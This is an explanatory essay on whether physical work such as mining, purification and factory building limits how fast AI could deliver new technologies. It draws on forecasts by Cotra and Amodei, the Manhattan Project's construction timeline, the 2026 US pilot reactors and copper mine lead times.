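# Physical limits on the speed of AI-driven technological progress: mining, purification and manufacturing

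## The argument that physical work sets the pace

How soon a new technology arrives depends on how long it takes to work out what to build and how long it takes to build it. Forecasters disagree sharply about what would happen if AI took over the first task. Some expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, to bring radically new technologies within a year or two. Others answer that mining ore, purifying materials and building factories would still take a long time, however good the design.

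Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent things far faster than people could. She writes that "a year or two into this process" they will likely have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" (quoted in Denain and Ho, 2026, *The missing half of AI futurism debates*). Molecular nanotechnology means proposed machines that would build objects by placing atoms or molecules one by one. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Cotra said there is a good chance that by 2050 the world will have gone through something like 10,000 years of progress.

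The main reply is that intelligence alone, however great, cannot remove the earth above an ore body or build a refinery. An AI that knew exactly where the rare metals were would still have to wait for them to be dug up. Some proponents add that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, would have needed about four years even if it had started with a complete blueprint.

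The dispute has become more pressing because AI already does a good part of AI research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, cites METR's measure of the longest tasks that a model completes with about 50% success, based on how long they take a skilled person. Those tasks took about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours early in 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, almost double its author's earlier guess. These figures all concern work at a computer and don't measure how fast an AI could get a mine opened.

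### The reply, premise by premise

Spelled out, the reply runs as follows.

1. A new technology is a physical object. To have it, someone must obtain materials and shape them.
2. Intelligence alone does not do that work. An AI without robots depends on human hands, and people need training, food and sleep.
3. A radically new product usually needs machines that nobody has yet made. Those machines need factories, and the factories need tools of their own, so the work forms a chain.
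4. Many links in the chain have a shortest possible duration, which a better plan cannot reduce by much.
5. The whole project therefore lasts at least as long as the physical links put end to end, even if the thinking takes no time at all.
6. For a technology as far from present industry as molecular nanotechnology, that total comes to much more than a year or two.

People who expect fast progress can accept that a series of steps takes at least as long as the steps in it, since this is arithmetic. Other parts of the argument are easier to dispute. Robots could replace human workers, and an AI that knew what existing machines can do might choose designs that need no new factories, at least for early versions. Whether a given step has a minimum duration, and how long that is, depends on the furnaces, mines and machine tools involved and can't be settled by a general argument. Much of the disagreement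 is about how severe physical bottlenecks are, since one can accept that they exist and still think they are too mild to matter.

### From "thinkism" to the returns to intelligence

The argument that physical work sets the pace is older than today's AI systems. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made it in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. He was responding to the idea of the Singularity, in which a machine smarter than people would design a still smarter one, and so on until every technical problem had been solved. He quotes a version in which the machine solves protein design in a few hours and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology.

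Kelly thought that this story confused intelligence with work. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that problems can be solved just by thinking about them cleverly enough. He argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, which is a very large structure that somebody has to build, and that experiments on living things take "calendar time". He accepted that AI would speed up science, and hoped that it would do so significantly. His case against a transformation in two days is strong, but he doesn't give the numbers he would need to make a case against Cotra's year or two.

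*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argued that a superintelligence (AI far better than the best human experts at almost all cognitive work) could run experiments faster, run more of them in parallel and choose them better. It cites the Second World War as a precedent, since the war produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. It gives an admittedly subjective estimate that innovation ran three to four times faster during the war than in a similar period before it. At that rate, a ten-year programme would take about three years. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the speed-up people expect in thinking.

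Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recast the matter in 2024 as a question about quantities. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks about the marginal returns to intelligence: how much more a project gains from extra intelligence when everything else stays the same. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots add nothing. He imagines millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Five things would still hold them back:

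- the speed of the outside world
- a lack of data
- the intrinsic complexity of some systems, such as chaotic ones
- constraints from humans, including laws and habits
- physical laws

Amodei argues that the speed of the outside world limits work on hardware and materials as well as on cells and animals. Experiments often have to be done in sequence, so a major project may take a minimum amount of time that more intelligence cannot reduce. He also firmly rejects the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. In the long run, he expects AI to find ways around many of the limits, for instance by building instruments to collect missing data.

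*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are impossible to speed up or avoid. That is fair, but it does not show that nanotechnology will arrive within a year or two. For that to happen, workarounds would have to exist, and an AI would have to be able to find, build and use them in that time.

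### Measuring the delay

Processing time is how long one batch spends in a step, and throughput is how much material the step handles per day. A furnace that takes ten days to make a ten-tonne batch of metal has a processing time of ten days and a throughput of one tonne a day. With more money and robots, a producer could run ten such furnaces side by side and raise throughput to ten tonnes a day, but the first metal would still come out after ten days.

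Lead time is the time from deciding to build or order something to having it in use. If a new furnace has a lead time of 18 months, a company that orders one today gets no extra metal from it for a year and a half, however much the price of metal changes in the meantime.

A project can't finish faster than its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Suppose a factory's shell takes 12 months to build, its machines take 18 months to arrive, and installation, which needs both, takes another 6 months. The critical path runs through the machines and lasts 24 months, so building the shell in 3 months instead of 12 would not shorten the project.

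Doubling time is how long a stock of machines, power or output takes to double. For a steady, continuously compounding growth rate g, it is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by g. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in about one year at 70%.

Suppose a 36-month project consists of 12 months of thinking and 24 months of physical work, done one after the other. If AI makes the thinking s times faster and the physical work r times faster, the project takes 12/s + 24/r months.

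| Time spent thinking | Time spent on physical work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| about 9 hours (1,000 times faster) | 24 months | about 24 months |
| 12 months | 8 months (cut to a third) | 20 months |
| about 9 hours (1,000 times faster) | 8 months (cut to a third) | about 8 months |

Thinking a thousand times faster makes this project only one and a half times faster. Doing the physical work three times faster would shorten the project more, even if the thinking were no faster. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. Once one part of a job takes almost no time, the rest determines how long the job takes.

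The same calculation shows that even a small share of physical work can greatly lengthen the total time. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that another 500 years of progress would bring molecular nanotechnology, and says that superhuman AI with a hundredfold speed-up could develop it in about five years. That estimate assumes AI speeds up all the work equally. If 2% of the 500 years, or ten years, is physical work that AI cannot shorten, the other 490 years shrink to 4.9 and the total is about 15.

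The example makes the reply look stronger than it is in one respect, because it ignores how better thinking can reduce the amount of physical work. The 24 months might consist of three prototypes at 8 months each, two of which failed. An AI that got the design right the first time would build one prototype and finish in 8 months, even if no physical step went faster. How many such failures AI could avoid is a separate dispute, but records of past projects include time lost to human mistakes, so they overstate how long the physical work needs to take.

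### Physics, capacity, and rules or money

Physical work can be slow for different reasons. Sometimes the process itself takes time. Cells divide at their own rate, and a chemical reaction goes only as fast as its conditions allow. Building more factories does not shorten this delay, though a different process might. Sometimes there are too few machines or trained people, as in Amodei's example of pilots without planes. More machines help in this case, but they take time to build. And sometimes the equipment is ready, but the work lacks a permit or anyone willing to pay for it.

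Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, describes a case where money seems to have mattered a good deal. In a 2026 debate with Cotra, published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he recalls visiting a company six years earlier whose small wheeled robots delivered lunch on a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee does not think the hardware needed a major breakthrough. He suspects that the need for reliability engineering and human labour for upkeep, along with thin profit margins, slowed their spread. A buyer who badly wanted such robots and did not care about profit could presumably have had them sooner.

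Most waits combine these causes. An 18-month wait for a machine might include two months of machining, ten months in the maker's queue and six months for an export licence. Today's buyer has to wait the full 18 months. Estimates of what a determined AI-run economy could do should start from the two months of machining and then account for the time needed to clear the queue.

Cotra's case for speed deals mainly with rules and habits. In a January 2026 post, she describes a "self-sufficient" AI population, meaning AI systems with the chips, power plants, mines and robots to keep copying themselves if every human died. She thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years. In a note, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the AI is capable enough. She reasons that the industry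 is lightly regulated and keen on technology, and that its companies already automate what they can and could take over suppliers who lag behind. These are good reasons to expect little reluctance to adopt AI, but they leave open how long a willing company would need to open a mine.

### The first unit and production at scale

"Having" a technology can mean having one working example in a laboratory or having enough of them to change the world, and the two can be decades apart. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid robot with all the abilities expected of a person and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. Cotra asked him to imagine that output doubled every year, from 1,000 robots to 2,000 to 4,000. At that rate, the total built would pass 100 million in the seventeenth year and a billion in the twentieth, within Lee's range. If output doubled every three months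 instead, the total would pass 100 million in a little over four years.

Lee and Cotra could agree on when the first robot will arrive and still disagree by more than a decade on when the robot economy will. Lee accepts that growth in manufacturing is fairly predictable once it has begun. He worries more about repair, since a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is not worth making in millions. Cotra answers that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that these robots mainly need better software. If she is right, such software could make existing robots useful almost at once.

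The original exchange has the same ambiguity. Cotra's sentence is about what an AI civilisation would *develop*, so a single nanoscale assembler in a laboratory would arguably satisfy it. Much of the reply is about thousands of mines, refineries and power plants, which matter for producing technology at scale. Machines that copy themselves would nearly close the gap between developing one and having many. Cotra imagines microscopic machines, something like bacteria, that replicate within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Even if their number took a full day to double, one machine would become a trillion in 40 days, provided there was enough material and energy.

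### How hard is the technology to build?

Denain and Ho write that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI might become, but have rarely worked out how hard a particular technology would be to make or how long it would take. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published their essay in its newsletter in July 2026 as their own view. They find it quite plausible that automated AI research would soon produce AIs far better than human experts. But the claim that enough such AIs could build nanotechnology or starships in a couple of years assumes that a shortage of very able workers is the main thing holding technology back, and nobody knows whether that is true.

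Their remedy has three steps:

1. Pick one technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
2. Fix some assumptions about the AI: for instance that it can replace any remote worker and needs one H100 (a data-centre chip) to run, or how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control.
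3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Denain and Ho know of only one public attempt to estimate how fast an AI economy could build things, Damon Binder's study of solar power in an economy with abundant robot labour. They argue that economists' estimates of growth after AGI do not answer this question, because nobody can tell from a figure for world output when a particular machine could be built. Comparisons with fruit flies do not answer it either, in their view. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which shows that physical things can multiply that fast but is very little evidence about whether an AI economy would.

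Denain and Ho answer the objection that such engineering on paper never works by citing cases where it did. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years ahead of time. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successes. Another difficulty, which they partly concede, is that these calculations showed that something was possible but not when it would happen, while the third step of their procedure requires estimating a duration. Durations depend on lead times and processing times, and past attempts to build things quickly are a better guide to those.

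Some would object that nobody can model a superintelligence. Denain and Ho propose modeling something weaker, a billion AIs that each match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If these could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, the result would be less conclusive, since smarter AIs might find a route that the others had missed. But anyone who still expected smarter AIs to succeed that quickly would have to say what that route might be.

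## Building nuclear reactors and isotope plants

We can test the claim that the Manhattan Project would have taken about four years even with a complete blueprint against the historical record. Official histories give dates for each stage, so we can estimate how many months went into working out what to build and how many into building it.

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium, and almost none of either had been isolated in 1942. Uranium-235 is a rare form of uranium, very hard to separate from the common form. Plutonium forms when ordinary uranium spends time inside a nuclear reactor. Nobody knew which material would be ready first, so the Manhattan Project's leaders pursued both. A reactor "goes critical" when its chain reaction keeps going without an outside source of neutrons. This can happen at almost zero power, so a critical reactor may still be far from producing anything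 useful.

### The wartime schedule

President Roosevelt approved the atomic programme on 19 January 1942 and its full-scale factories on 28 December 1942. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010), an official history, gives dates for most of the main plants, and the National Park Service gives the dates when the B Reactor at Hanford, Washington, started up and reached full power.

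| Plant | Construction began | Operation began | First useful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor | November 1942 | 2 December 1942 | Measurements only |
| X-10, pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | February 1943 | 4 November 1943 | Plutonium by the end of November 1943 |
| Y-12, uranium separation by magnets, Oak Ridge | 18 February 1943 | October 1943 (trial runs) | About 200 grams of partly enriched uranium by the end of February 1944 |
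| K-25, uranium separation by gaseous diffusion, Oak Ridge | June 1943 (power plant), September 1943 (main building) | Early 1945 | Material for Y-12 in 1945 |
| B Reactor, Hanford | 27 August 1943 | 26 September 1944 | Full production power in February 1945 |

By the end of the war the project had cost about $2.2 billion. K-25 alone cost $500 million and had 12,000 operators, while Y-12 needed almost 22,000 workers by the spring of 1945. Hanford's population reached 50,000 in the summer of 1944.

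Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first reactor from 400 tons of graphite and 56 tons of uranium metal and oxide. It started at half a watt and had no cooling system, so it was little help to the engineers who had to design a large one. The chemical company DuPont then built the X-10 reactor in about nine months, and broke ground for the B Reactor before X-10 was running.

The uranium plants had the most trouble. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, and his colleagues had decided not to build pilot plants, the small trial versions that companies normally build before a full-sized plant. In January 1943 Groves told the contractors at Y-12 to have the first "racetrack", a large ring of magnets and vacuum tanks, running by 1 July. Trial runs did not begin until October. Tanks leaked, welds failed and operators made frequent mistakes. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil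 short-circuited the magnets, and on 15 December Groves shut the racetrack down. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

Crews started on K-25's main building before anyone could make one crucial component well enough. As the problems at both plants grew worse in 1944, Groves added another uranium plant, S-50, based on a process the Navy had developed. S-50 was to be more than twenty times the size of the Navy's own plant, and Groves gave the contractor ninety days to bring it into operation.

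Hanford went more smoothly. DuPont's crews began with the water-cooling plant and started on the B Reactor itself in February 1944. They finished its base and shield by mid-May, spent about a month stacking the graphite and fitting the top shield, and needed two more months for wiring and pipes. The reactor went critical 13 months after work on the water plant began. (Some accounts date the start of construction to June 1943, which makes the total almost 16 months.) Soon after start-up, the reactor's power began to fall because a by-product of the chain reaction was absorbing neutrons. DuPont had built more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, so the operators were able to solve the problem by loading more uranium.

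### What a perfect blueprint would have saved

The first atomic test, on 16 July 1945, used plutonium, so the plutonium route gives the simplest estimate. Its stages overlapped somewhat, because design work continued through 1943, but they divide roughly as follows.

| Stage | Actual months | Months with a perfect blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Research and choice of method (January 1942 to January 1943) | 12 | 0 |
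| Land, workers' housing and final drawings (to August 1943) | 7 | 3 |
| Building the reactor (to September 1944) | 13 | 10 to 13 |
| Fixing faults and raising power (to February 1945) | 5 | 1 |
| Accumulating and processing plutonium, preparing the test (to July 1945) | 5 | 5 |
| Total | about 42 | 19 to 22 |

The last column is an estimate and depends on these assumptions:

- The clock starts on 19 January 1942, and the builders have from the first day the money and authority that Groves had later.
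- The blueprint is right in every detail, so nobody needs a pilot plant or a redesign.
- The builders use only the plutonium route.
- Suppliers can make enough pure graphite and uranium by the time the reactor is ready for them.
- Crews finish the chemical separation plant while other crews build the reactor.
- Construction goes at the pace of Hanford, or up to three months faster because the drawings are ready.
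- The reactors make plutonium as fast as they did in 1945, and the final steps take as long as they did then.

The assumption about suppliers is the weakest. Fermi's reactor contained six tons of uranium metal, and the design for each Hanford reactor required 200 tons. If refiners had needed six months longer than the builders, the total would rise to between 25 and 28 months.

Even then the four-year claim would be wrong. The actual Manhattan Project took about three and a half years from Roosevelt's first approval, and only about two and a half from his approval of the factories, even though its staff also had to do the research. With a perfect blueprint, about two years seems more realistic. Counting from an earlier date, such as the first government research in 1939, does not justify the four-year figure, because the blueprint would have made that research unnecessary.

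Part of the argument still holds, however. Removing all of the research and nearly all of the mistakes would have made the project only about twice as fast. Even the best plan could not have produced the plutonium within a few weeks.

Much of the saving would come from not having to pursue several approaches at once. Groves told the Chicago scientists that time was worth more than money, and that they should pursue more than one approach if no design stood out. With a blueprint, he could have left out Y-12, K-25 and S-50 and sent their workers to sites that needed them, such as Hanford. In the summer of 1943, DuPont had to stop work on Hanford's separation plants because it was short of labour and final drawings, and by the end of the year its crews had only dug two huge holes for them. At Y-12, too, designers could not produce drawings fast enough to keep up with the builders.

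A blueprint would have helped less with shortages of materials and skill. Y-12's magnets needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. A cleverer planner might have thought of such substitutes sooner, but the plant also ran short of electronic tubes, generators and skilled workers. Its operator had to hire and train almost 5,000 people before the first machines ran.

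Extra money would have affected the two parts of the wait for plutonium differently. Under DuPont's procedure for X-10, uranium from the reactor had to sit for several weeks while its radioactivity died down before chemists could extract the plutonium. More workers would not have shortened this processing time. The months spent accumulating enough material depended on throughput, so twice as many reactors could have roughly halved that time, if there had been enough people to build and run the extra ones.

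Conditions in this case were also fairly favourable for building from a blueprint, because American industry in 1942 already knew how to make graphite, aluminium, pumps and concrete, though not always in the amounts or purity required. A technology that needed several generations of new tools would leave much more physical work to do after the design was finished.

### Peacetime reactors

Reactors took longer to build after the war. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York began building a graphite research reactor in 1947 and started it up in August 1950. The reactor used technology similar to X-10's but took about three years instead of nine months, partly because it was more powerful. Its builders also lacked the secrecy of wartime, which the Department of Energy's history describes as an overwhelming advantage because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime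 politics. At Oak Ridge, for example, about 3,000 residents had to leave their homes within weeks.

Power stations take much longer still. Construction times for large reactors, from the first concrete to commercial operation and leaving out any earlier licence review, vary a great deal:

- Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in Japan took four years, from November 1992 to November 1996.
- Fuqing 5 in China took a little under six years, from May 2015 to January 2021, and five to six years is typical for recent Chinese reactors.
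- Vogtle 3 in the American state of Georgia took over ten years, from March 2013 to July 2023.
- Flamanville 3 in France took 17 years from its first concrete in December 2007 just to be connected to the grid.

Comparing the four modern plants with Hanford's B Reactor, which took 13 months to build, would be unfair because the B Reactor generated no electricity and had no containment building, the thick shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. A modern power reactor also produces more than ten times as much heat. But physical limits cannot explain the differences in construction time among the four modern plants, because they do much the same job.

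Sanmen 1 in China suggests that Western regulation is only part of the reason reactors take longer to build in the West than in China. Chinese crews built it under Chinese rules, to the same American design as Vogtle 3, and it still took more than nine years. It was the first of its kind, and an American supplier had to redesign its coolant pumps during construction. A perfect design would have prevented that delay. Yet Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 was also the first of its design and took only four years. Japanese companies had been building reactors steadily for decades, while American ones had almost stopped, so practice seems to matter as much as a finished design.

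### The American pilot reactors of 2025 and 2026

A recent American programme tested how much faster companies could build reactors if the government changed the rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to approve at least three test reactors, with the goal of each going critical by 4 July 2026. The companies had to pay for everything themselves. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) cites Kathryn Huff, a former head of the department's nuclear energy office, who said that research reactors typically take at least two years from the start of construction, and that few if any had been built as fast as the order required.

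Four reactors went critical by the deadline, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026), a report in an energy trade magazine. The last did so at 12:20 a.m. on the day of the deadline. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) adds a fifth reactor, which missed the deadline by a month.

| Reactor | Place | Went critical in 2026 | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
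| Antares's Mark-0 | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June | Under a year |
| Valar's Ward 250 | Utah | 18 June | Nine months from an empty site |
| Deployable Energy's Unity | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June | About 150 days from the start of the project |
| Aalo's Critical Test Reactor | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July | Eight to ten months from ground-breaking |
| Oklo's Groves-1 | Texas | 5 August | Under a year from ground-breaking |

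Most of these times come from the companies themselves. Aalo claims eight months in a statement from the Department of Energy (2026), while Freedom Bunker puts Aalo's time at about ten. Deployable Energy gave the figure of 150 days for Unity, according to the blog post *The Race to Criticality* (genathekernel, 2026). *Four U.S. Nuclear Companies Recognized for Critical Milestone* (Tomorrow's World Today) gives the time for Mark-0, and Oklo (2026) gives the time for Groves-1.

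The results are still impressive, since even the slower figures are less than half of Huff's two years. But they cover only the projects that finished first. The department had picked 11 projects in August 2025, and only three met the deadline. Unity entered through a successor programme, which selected it in April 2026. On 22 November three more American microreactors, including the Idaho laboratory's own, MARVEL, were still preparing to start. MARVEL's coolant system had arrived only in September and its fuel only in November, so waiting for parts and fuel delayed it, as well as paperwork.

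The companies saved time partly by attempting less. All four reactors that met the deadline did so with zero-power tests, in which the chain reaction sustains itself but gives off almost no heat. They are closer to Fermi's half-watt reactor of 1942 than to a power station. Hanford's B Reactor went critical almost 22 months after Fermi's. POWER reports that Aalo is testing its liquid-sodium coolant separately, in a prototype with no nuclear fuel, and hopes to generate electricity from a second reactor in 2027. Antares has taken Mark-0 apart to make room for a successor, which it plans to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

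Valar went furthest. Its reactor had its cooling and control systems in place when it went critical, and the company began raising the power within days. On 1 July it used the reactor to run a computer chip, according to genathekernel. But its nine months are counted from an empty site, and the design was well advanced before they began. POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026) describes a full-scale prototype without nuclear fuel, which had been through five months of heat and pressure tests by August 2025, and a separate test core that went critical at a government facility that November. Valar also built the reactor in California and had it flown to Utah in three military cargo planes.

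The government helped mainly by changing who had to approve the reactors. Commercial reactors normally need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent regulator. In the pilot programme, the Department of Energy approved the reactors and the NRC only advised, according to Michigan Public (2025). For the 11 designs, the department assigned about 30 of its own experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC, and each company had a team of officials to speed up its application.

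The department also rewrote its own safety orders and gave them to the companies before the public knew they existed. Brumfiel found that officials cut over 750 pages, leaving about a third of the original length. They merged seven security directives totaling more than 500 pages into one of 23 pages. They dropped the principle that operators should keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit, and stopped requiring a designated engineer for each critical safety system. A lawyer who used to work at the NRC said that dropping the dose principle could mean less concrete shielding and longer shifts.

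In *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, a statement for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lyman (2026) objects that the new standards are vague and hard to enforce, and that they leave too much to the companies. Huff agreed that the dose principle was worth reconsidering, because regulators had often applied it too strictly. But she thought the public should have had a chance to discuss the changes.

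It is hard to tell how many months the shorter rules saved. Christopher Hanson, a former chairman of the NRC, doubted that they would simplify reviews, because the detailed versions had told contractors exactly how to comply. The new route to approval probably mattered more. Valar received preliminary approval of its safety analysis in February 2026 and final approval on 23 April, and its reactor went critical eight weeks later, so most of the construction must have overlapped with the review. According to Freedom Bunker, the NRC once took almost 42 months to review a design by NuScale. That is as long as the whole atomic programme took from Roosevelt's first approval to the first test. The NRC now aims to review a new type of reactor in about 18 months and a repeat in 12.

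AI may already be shortening the paperwork. Microsoft says its software cut Aalo's permitting process by 92% (reported in POWER). That figure comes from the vendor and doesn't measure how much sooner the reactor went critical. An applicant that finishes its documents faster may still have to wait for the regulator to read them.

### How much of the delay is physical

Most of the time it usually takes to build a small test reactor does not seem to be due to physical limits. If two years is normal and the fastest companies needed eight to ten months, then physical limits do not explain the other 14 to 16 months. X-10 was built in nine months in 1943, with much worse tools, and was making plutonium by the end of the month in which it started up. These cases do not establish a minimum build time, but they suggest that a builder with a finished design, ready fuel and no wait for approval could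 get a small reactor running in well under a year.

The minimum construction time for large power reactors is harder to judge. Japan's four years is the best guide to what a practised industry can do, so at least six of Vogtle 3's ten years probably came from lost practice, late design changes and problems with suppliers and rules. Sanmen's similar delay suggests that American rules were not the main cause of delay during construction. They added more time before it, as NuScale's 42 months of review show. Japan's four years include ordinary working hours and the lead times of large parts, so they are only an upper limit on the physical minimum, and how far below that a large plant could go is unknown.

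Small reactors would also have to be widely deployed before they contributed much to the electricity supply. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026), in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*, report that experts think this could still take years. The pilot programme provides little evidence of how safe wide deployment would be under the shorter rules. A reactor running at almost zero power builds up very little radioactive waste and hardly needs cooling, so an accident would do far less harm than one at a power station. It will be a more serious test of the rules when the companies run their reactors at full power.

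## Opening a copper mine

The wartime reactor builders got most of their materials from industries that already existed. An economy that doubled its output every year couldn't do that for long, because it would soon need more metal than today's mines produce. Copper is a good test of this limit because nearly every machine that makes or uses electricity contains it, its ore is getting poorer, and companies take about 16 years on average to turn a newly found deposit into a working mine.

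### From discovery to concentrate

A mine begins with drilling. Geologists pull cylinders of rock out of the ground, and laboratories measure how much copper each one contains. If the results are good, the company drills more holes, closer together, until it can estimate the size and richness of the deposit. Engineers then write a feasibility study, which sets out how they would dig up the ore, what plant they would need and whether the mine would make a profit. The company also needs permits and investors.

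Once it has both, crews build roads, power lines, a water supply and a processing plant. At an open-pit mine they also remove the overburden, which is the soil and worthless rock on top of the ore.

When the mine opens, crushers break the ore into small pieces, and mills grind these into a powder fine enough to free the grains of copper mineral from the rest of the rock. In the next step, flotation, operators mix the powder with water and chemicals that make the copper minerals repel water, then blow air through the mixture. The copper minerals stick to the bubbles and rise as a froth. The dried froth, or concentrate, is about 30% copper, and smelters and refineries turn it into pure metal.

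Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan (2024), in *Mine development times*, give average times for 34 copper mines that opened between 2002 and 2023.

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration and studies | 12.4 years |
| End of studies to the decision to build | 1.4 years |
| Construction to start-up | 2.4 years |
| Total | 16.2 years |

All three work for the data company S&P Global. The American mining industry's trade association, which wants faster permits, supported their study and agreed on its scope but supplied no data.

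S&P's latest figures, in *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), cover all metals together. The 203 working mines took an average of 14 years to open. Another 29 that have had feasibility studies but have not opened are expected to take nearly 30 years on average, which brings the overall average to 16. Including unopened mines also raises the average for copper. Bonakdarpour and colleagues put that average at 24.1 years, assuming that any mine without a planned date starts in 2030.

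Lead times seem to be growing. Manalo (2025), in *From 6 years to 18 years*, puts the average at 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024, nearly three times the 1990s average. Part of this increase may come from how S&P chose its sample. The 2026 study includes only deposits discovered since 1990, so any of its mines that opened in the 1990s must have taken less than ten years. Slower mines discovered at the same time count only towards later decades' averages.

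Manalo (2023) reports that the fastest of the 127 mines in an earlier S&P study took six years to go from discovery to production, and the slowest took 32. Laos is the fastest country, at roughly ten years across all metals, according to the International Copper Association Australia (2024). Even six years is far too long for anyone who hopes to go from an undiscovered deposit to new technologies within a year or two.

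### What sets the pace

Manalo (2026) attributes most of the delays at mines due to open from 2026 onwards to permits. One example is the Resolution copper project in Arizona, where geologists discovered the deposit in 1995. Native American tribes regard the site as sacred, and federal agencies have withdrawn and paused the project's permits. In March 2026 a court allowed the owners to take over the land, and the project's environmental impact statement won final approval. The owners still need state permits for water, air and mining waste, and an executive at Rio Tinto, the company developing the mine, said it might not open until the mid-2030s.

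Permits can't explain all of the delay. They can take seven to ten years in the United States but only about two in Canada and Australia, according to Manalo's 2023 study. Yet when Bonakdarpour and colleagues include unopened mines, the average lead time is 29 years in the United States, 27 in Canada and 20 in Australia. If Canadian permits take about two years, other causes must account for most of the remaining 25.

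Part of the delay in opening a copper mine comes from financing. The owners of the Bystrinskoye mine in Russia finished their feasibility study in 2011 but had trouble raising funds, and the mine opened only in 2018, 32 years after the deposit's discovery, according to Manalo (2024). S&P Global's *Mining sector's failure to seek new copper jeopardizes entire energy transition* cites analysts who say that swings in copper prices and government policy also discourage companies from opening mines. Investors have to commit money years before they know what the copper will sell for. An AI-run economy that was sure to need the metal would have less reason to wait.

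According to Manalo's 2023 study, recent copper projects have mostly been deep, low-grade deposits, which need a lot of drilling to map and a lot of infrastructure to mine.

Very little of the 12.4 years before the end of the studies seems physically necessary. One drill hole takes days or weeks, and a company with more rigs can drill many holes at once. Geologists need the results from one round of holes to decide where to drill the next, so they can't drill them all at once. But a few rounds with enough rigs would take months or perhaps a couple of years.

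Physical limits matter more during construction. Extra trucks speed up the removal of overburden until they get in each other's way, and concrete needs time to harden. Deep mines are harder to speed up. Resolution's ore lies about a kilometre down, and a crew sinking a shaft can dig only at the bottom, where there is little room for more machines.

By contrast, a piece of ore passes through crushing, grinding and flotation in only minutes or hours, so throughput limits a working mine.

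Builders could also skip exploration by choosing deposits that geologists have already mapped. Known deposits contain about 980 million tonnes of copper that companies could mine profitably today, or about 43 years of production at the current rate. If a government waived the permits and funding were available, the average wait would fall from 16 years to the 2.4 years of construction. Robots working day and night might open a shallow pit in one to two years, but this is a guess because S&P's averages come from mines built at an ordinary pace.

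### How much rock a tonne of copper takes

An ore's grade is the share of the rock that is the wanted metal. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reviews the evidence on copper grades in an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Mined copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Producing a tonne of copper therefore took about 50 tonnes of ore in 1900 and takes about 200 today, or slightly more because flotation loses some of the metal. The 200 tonnes become about 3.3 tonnes of concentrate and almost 197 tonnes of waste. A mine that produces 100,000 tonnes of copper a year has to process about 55,000 tonnes of ore a day, in addition to removing the overburden.

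Binder assumes that the cost of mining and milling a tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's grade. If the grade falls from 0.5% to 0.25%, the mine has to dig and grind twice as much rock for each tonne of copper, so it needs about twice as much machinery and energy. Smelting costs stay the same, because the smelter receives concentrate that is still 30% copper.

Binder's rule is approximate and falls between the results of two studies. Fizaine and Court, whom Binder cites, compared 34 metals and found that halving the grade raises the energy needed to produce a metal by about 50%. This is less than the rule implies, partly because they included smelting. Koppelaar and Koppelaar looked at mining and milling alone and found a steeper rise than the rule implies, because poorer ore often needs finer grinding.

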